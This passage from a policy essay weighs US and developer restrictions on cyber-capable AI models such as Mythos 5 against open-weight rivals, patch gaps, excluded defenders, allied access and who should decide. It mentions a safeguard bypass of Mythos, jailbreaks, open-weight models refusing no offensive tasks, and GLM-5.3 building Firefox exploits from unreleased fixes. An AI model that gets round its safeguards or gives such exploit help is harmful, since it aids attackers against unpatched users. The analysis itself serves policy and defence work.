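The October figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores depend on only a few tests.

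The October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened since July. AISI measures the gap up to the day an open-weight model came out, while Epoch measures it up to the date of its comparison, so Epoch's figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out a few weeks later.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on general ability, rather than cyber ability specifically. This suggests that open-weight models may catch up faster in general ability than in hacking.

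The lag will also vary between models, and nobody can know in advance how long a particular restriction will keep the capability from attackers. Ferren gives a range of three to eight months for Chinese models in general, and what defenders should attempt depends on where in that range the lag falls.

### What the delay is worth

A restriction can delay an attacker by at most the time until an equivalent open-weight model appears. If the attacker gets the capability sooner through an unauthorised account or a jailbreak, the delay is shorter:

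Delay = months until an equivalent open-weight model − months by which the attacker gets access earlier

If the open-weight release comes five months after the restricted model, an attacker who gains access to the restricted model three months before that release is delayed by only two months. Attackers who never gain access are delayed by the full five. A restriction is therefore still useful after one leak, unless the people who get access would have done most of the damage.

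The delay helps defenders only if they use it. In an invented example, a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders close 1,000 of them a month:

| Delay | Flaws closed | Flaws left when attackers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 months | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 months | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If there were 10,000 flaws and defenders closed only 100 a month, a five-month delay would leave 9,500 for attackers to use. If defenders closed 5,000 a month, they would finish in two months, and the last three months of the delay would give no further protection. A developer can therefore help as much by speeding up maintainers' repairs as by extending the restriction. An attacker may need just one of the remaining flaws, so closing half of them may not halve the number of successful attacks.

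Repair seems to be slower than discovery, as it was in Project Glasswing. Some people called October's rush of public announcements of critical flaws "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to such flaws were strained. He also thinks the system may be working as it should, since more people and money are going into repairs. He expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. On either reading, defenders seem unlikely to clear the backlog within a five-month lag.

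A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, often before users have installed it. Security specialists call the time between publication and installation the patch gap. Exploiting it used to require a lot of skill and time, or access to a restricted model.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment on this gap. In an offline test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox without help, using fixes that had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome, but they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. They point out that phone operating systems and router firmware have patch gaps too.

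Defenders who use a head start to publish thousands of fixes just before a capable open-weight model appears may leave slow users worse off for a while, because attackers can then use the fixes to find the flaws. People who install updates quickly get most of the benefit. For organisations as slow to update as those that WannaCry hit in 2017, a five-month head start may give only a month or two of protection, or none.

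None of these sources measures the time between discovering a flaw and installing its fix across a large number of flaws. That measurement would help more in judging how useful a restriction is than another estimate of the open-weight lag.

### Whether an imperfect barrier still helps

Supporters of restriction can reply that an imperfect barrier can still help. It may deter novices, make attacks take more effort, and leave evidence that helps someone catch the attacker. Anthropic makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, and tries to increase the effort needed to find them.

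How much safeguards raise an attacker's costs depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that getting useful help from a safeguarded model takes $20,000 of skilled work, while an open-weight model gives the same help for $500. The safeguards then add at most $500 to the attacker's costs, because the attacker can use the open-weight model instead. But if only the safeguarded model is capable enough to break into the target, the attacker has to pay the full $20,000 or give up. Safeguards therefore raise costs most for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

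Open-weight models are already cheap for what they can do. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42. In July, AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with each of two Claude Opus models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the attack.

These models' own safeguards do little to deter novices. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

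A novice still has to get such a model running, and large models need expensive hardware. Many novices would presumably rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor and ban customers as developers of closed models do. This would hinder beginners somewhat, but only if hosting companies look for misuse.

The argument about evidence is stronger. A closed developer can see patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did when it traced the distillation campaigns, and pass what it learns to other companies or the police. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with it on their own computers. Attackers who consider this may choose a weaker model to avoid being watched, which would reduce the harm they can do.

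The evidence deters people more when someone can punish them. Anthropic's tracing didn't end fraudulent use from China, where American police can't make arrests. A ransomware criminal in Ohio who submitted a passport and a selfie to get access would take a much larger risk.

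## Who bears the cost and who should decide

Even a restriction that delays attackers by several months also shuts out people who would have used the model for defence. The argument for restriction therefore also depends on the claim that the restriction prevents more harm than it causes to the people it excludes (premise 6).

### The people left out

Several groups of defenders lacked access at some point in 2026, though most were better placed by December.

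| Group | What kept them out | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders in other countries | The June export controls | Can apply to Anthropic; OpenAI's programme doesn't cover every region |
| Foreign staff of American companies | The June export controls | No published US rule bars them |
| Small organisations | Few places, mostly for makers of widely used software | Can apply, but need evidence of their work |
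| Independent researchers | Programmes that took only organisations | Can apply for the lower tiers |
| Volunteer maintainers | Few places | Anthropic offers free scans of open-source projects |
| Foreign safety institutes | The June export controls | AISI has since tested Mythos 5 |

Organisations excluded from a programme still benefit when its members get flaws in widely used software fixed. But nobody in the programme will check a Nairobi hospital's own booking software, or notice that the hospital has left a server open to the internet.

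The trade-off can be written as

Net benefit = attacks the restriction prevents − (excluded defenders × attacks each would have prevented)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a five-month restriction prevents 500 break-ins, but that every 50 organisations it excludes would together have prevented one break-in if they had had the model. Excluding 10,000 organisations then allows 200 break-ins, so the restriction still prevents 300 on balance. Excluding 40,000 allows 800, which is more than the restriction prevents. The developer could make the restriction a net benefit again by admitting more than 15,000 of those organisations, without opening the model to everyone. Nobody has measured either effect for a real model, so both supporters and critics of restriction are relying on judgement.

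Computing power, as well as trust, can limit how many organisations get access. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them.

### What happened to allies

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in early June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost this access days later because of the export controls, but the EU had only been offered access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* quotes an ENISA official confirming that the agency had no active access, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports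 that the two sides were still negotiating how to keep the model secure. Some of the delay that followed might have happened without the export controls.

Canada was further along. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reports that its national cybersecurity agency joined the Mythos Preview programme on 2 June, ten days before the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded publicly in Ireland on 14 June, before the G7 summit in France. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that he said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. He may also have given the other G7 leaders the same warning, though Ferren says only that he "reportedly" did.

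At the G7 summit, several countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It would have given them wider access to advanced American models. According to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, the partners could have been countries or companies. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders promised closer coordination on AI but were still discussing the scheme on the final day. In August, after the US government had finished its own framework for early access, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

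ENISA finally got access to Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says ENISA did not get it. Anthropic's October changes seem to have opened that version to organisations outside the United States. Allied defenders therefore had much better access in December than in June, but they could lose it because the Commerce Department can still reimpose its controls.

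### The critics and the best replies to them

The most immediate complaint was about lost time. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls risked wasting a short period in which American defenders had better tools than their adversaries. Stamos made the same case in support of the security executives' open letter, telling Axios that China was already stockpiling vulnerabilities and that shutting down the best American models was "absolutely foolish".

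The controls lasted 18 days, though, about 12% of a five-month lead, and some infrastructure operators regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days. Defenders also had a large backlog of known flaws to repair in the meantime. The lost time hurt defenders, but probably only slightly.

The loss of trust may last longer. Ferren points out that American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the US is safer if its allies can defend those systems. He doubts that allies will adopt American models if Washington can withdraw them without warning. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London expects such countries to build their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

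So far, allies seem to be hedging their reliance on American technology rather than ending it. The EU kept negotiating for access to Mythos after the shutdown. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments' attitude to American technology is that they will "build around" what they can't use, though Cohere would benefit if they did.

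Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, objects to the volatility of US policy in June. The government did not publish what it learned, which weakens the reply that officials should change their minds as they learn more and that Anthropic had improved its safeguards by the end of the month.

Chatham House's stronger objection is that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments need in a crisis. AISI, a British body, ran the Zero Energy tests and the comparison between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A permanent version of the June order would have kept AISI from testing Anthropic's strongest models. The American testing centre, CAISI, could do some of this work, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls.

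Hurel accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access. She is concerned about who sets the levels, whether they publish their criteria, and what an excluded user can do about it. She also warns of capture, because without a common standard each developer negotiates with the government alone, and a company already in trouble with the government can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. The need to keep the tests secret is the best argument against disclosure, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners.

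Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is more sceptical of restriction itself. The Washington think tank argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and takes money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027.

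Restriction and repair don't have to compete, however. A developer's access rules cost the government little, and nothing suggests that they caused the proposed cut. A temporary restriction can also provide time for repairs. The Stimson Center concedes that one may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. The center's worry about power is harder to answer, because companies and agencies that gain control during an emergency may not give it up afterwards.

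### Acting on uncertain evidence

The US government's best defence is that it could not wait for better evidence. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the Fable 5 bypass on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. The Commerce Department's letter followed on 12 June. According to the article, officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

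Shutting down a model can make sense even when the danger is unlikely, because a shutdown can be reversed, unlike data theft or a ransomware attack on a hospital. Adding safeguards to a model that is probably below a threshold can make sense for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, and that leaving the model on would cause $500 million of damage a day if the bypass is as bad as officials fear. The shutdown then has the lower expected cost if there is more than a 4% chance that they are right.

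An official who puts the probability at 10% on the first day should shut the model down. But suppose tests over the next few days show that freely available models can do the same things, and the estimate falls to 1%. Each further day of shutdown then costs $20 million to avoid an expected $5 million of damage.

This reasoning supports a short emergency pause much better than an open-ended one. The government did not have to accept the claim by Anthropic and the security executives that other models could do the same things, but it needed a quick way to check it. The strongest argument for keeping the controls until 30 June is that Anthropic needed time to block the bypass.

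Intelligence agencies did see the wider threat as urgent. Later in June, the Five Eyes alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of AI that could cripple governments and businesses. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Three weeks is a long time on that schedule, so stopping attackers quickly matters more, but keeping defenders waiting also does more harm. Those defenders included parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

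### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Hours or days | Knows its model best | Weak | Sells the model |
| Government by individual letter | About a day in June | Has secret intelligence | Weak | Uses the models and has disputes with their makers |
| Statutory process | Slow to create, potentially fast to use | Can require outside experts | Strongest | Companies lobby over the rules |
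| International arrangement | Slowest | Can pool several countries' testing | Mostly to its members | Members compete with each other |

A company can act quickly and knows its own model. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. But a company has limited knowledge of foreign spies' plans, and an applicant it rejects may never learn why. Its financial interests can also favor either wide or restricted access, because wide access brings in revenue and a model "too dangerous to release" attracts attention. Ferren adds that developers preparing to sell shares to the public may find it harder to justify paying for defenders' access.

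The government acted just as fast when it issued its June order by private letter, but it had conflicts of interest too. The Pentagon was in a legal battle with Anthropic after calling the company a "supply chain risk". Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that uses a model to attack foreign systems has some reason to keep it from foreign defenders. There is no evidence that this motivated the June order, but outsiders can't check because the letter was private.

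The warning also came from an interested party. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and develops rival models. It had told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to harm a competitor. Even so, in a good process someone independent would have tested the claim before a shutdown or immediately after.

A statutory process would set out in law who can restrict a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Anthropic favours such a process for blocking unsafe releases. Hurel points to the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. In the spring, a European Commission spokesperson said that once these powers took effect in August, the Commission would use them if necessary to get access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European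 Commission access to new model*. ENISA got the model in September, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether the powers helped. The right to evaluate a model also doesn't include permission to use it to defend power stations.

Passing a law is slow, which is the usual objection to legislation, but a law can authorise quick decisions. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI law could similarly let officials suspend a model immediately, but require independent testing and a published reason to keep it suspended for more than a week or two. Under such a law, the government could have acted on Jassy's warning just as fast, and Anthropic would have had somewhere to contest the decision.

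Only an international arrangement could give allies a say. Geist (2026), in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, wants Canada to use its trade talks with the US to get a legal assurance that Canadian companies will face the same security requirements as American ones and will not be excluded by nationality. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that existing export-control groups have too many members and update their lists too slowly to keep up with AI, and it proposes a smaller coalition. Allies would have some bargaining power because countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry.

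Even a small coalition would struggle to decide on individual models quickly enough. Between the G7 summit in June and ENISA's access in September, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to the public. Allies would do better to agree in advance that no member will cut off another's vetted defenders without notice, and leave decisions about individual models to national authorities. This agreement would still not protect countries outside the coalition, and Chatham House warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a security gap.

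### Alternatives to restriction

Critics ask for wider defensive access more often than any other change, and some developers agree. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which other organisations support, urges governments to expand trusted access faster, starting with critical infrastructure. It also recommends giving hospitals, water utilities and local governments hands-on help through security providers. That help matters because a water utility with one IT employee may not have time to learn how to use Mythos, even if Anthropic approves its application. OpenAI would profit from wider use of its models, but the letter recommends using cheaper models for most of the work and keeping the strongest ones for the hardest problems.

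More access will produce more reports of flaws, and maintainers already can't keep up. Public money for repairs addresses this backlog directly. Ferren wants the US government to pay for defenders' access where companies won't, and to support testing of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems. The sums so far are small. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations is less than 1% of the proposed cut to CISA's budget.

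Unlike restriction, funding doesn't depend on keeping anything from attackers. Once users install a fix, the flaw is useless to an attacker with Mythos, Kimi or any other model. But funding can't replace restriction in the first weeks after a breakthrough, because money doesn't immediately produce experienced maintainers, and some old equipment is very hard to update.

Publishing criteria for access would take little effort. The open letter to Lutnick called for an "open, scientific and transparent process", and Hurel proposes that governments and developers start before formal standards are ready by agreeing on common terms, what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do to qualify. With such criteria, a Canadian hospital would have known in June whether it could expect access and what evidence to prepare. Unfair decisions would also be easier to challenge, though the criteria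 would not guarantee correct ones.

Fixed waiting periods before general release are also predictable and could apply equally to every company, but their length is hard to choose. Hurel asks whether the 30 days in the June executive order is what a cyber review needs or just what the parties could agree on. If defenders close 1,000 of 10,000 flaws a month, as in the earlier invented example, they would close a tenth of the flaws during a 30-day wait and three tenths during a 90-day wait.

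Those repairs happen only if defenders have the model during the wait. The June order lets the government have it first. If an equivalent open-weight model will arrive on the same date regardless, each day of exclusive government access shortens everyone else's head start by a day. A waiting period would do more good if vetted defenders, including those in allied countries, got the model on the first day.
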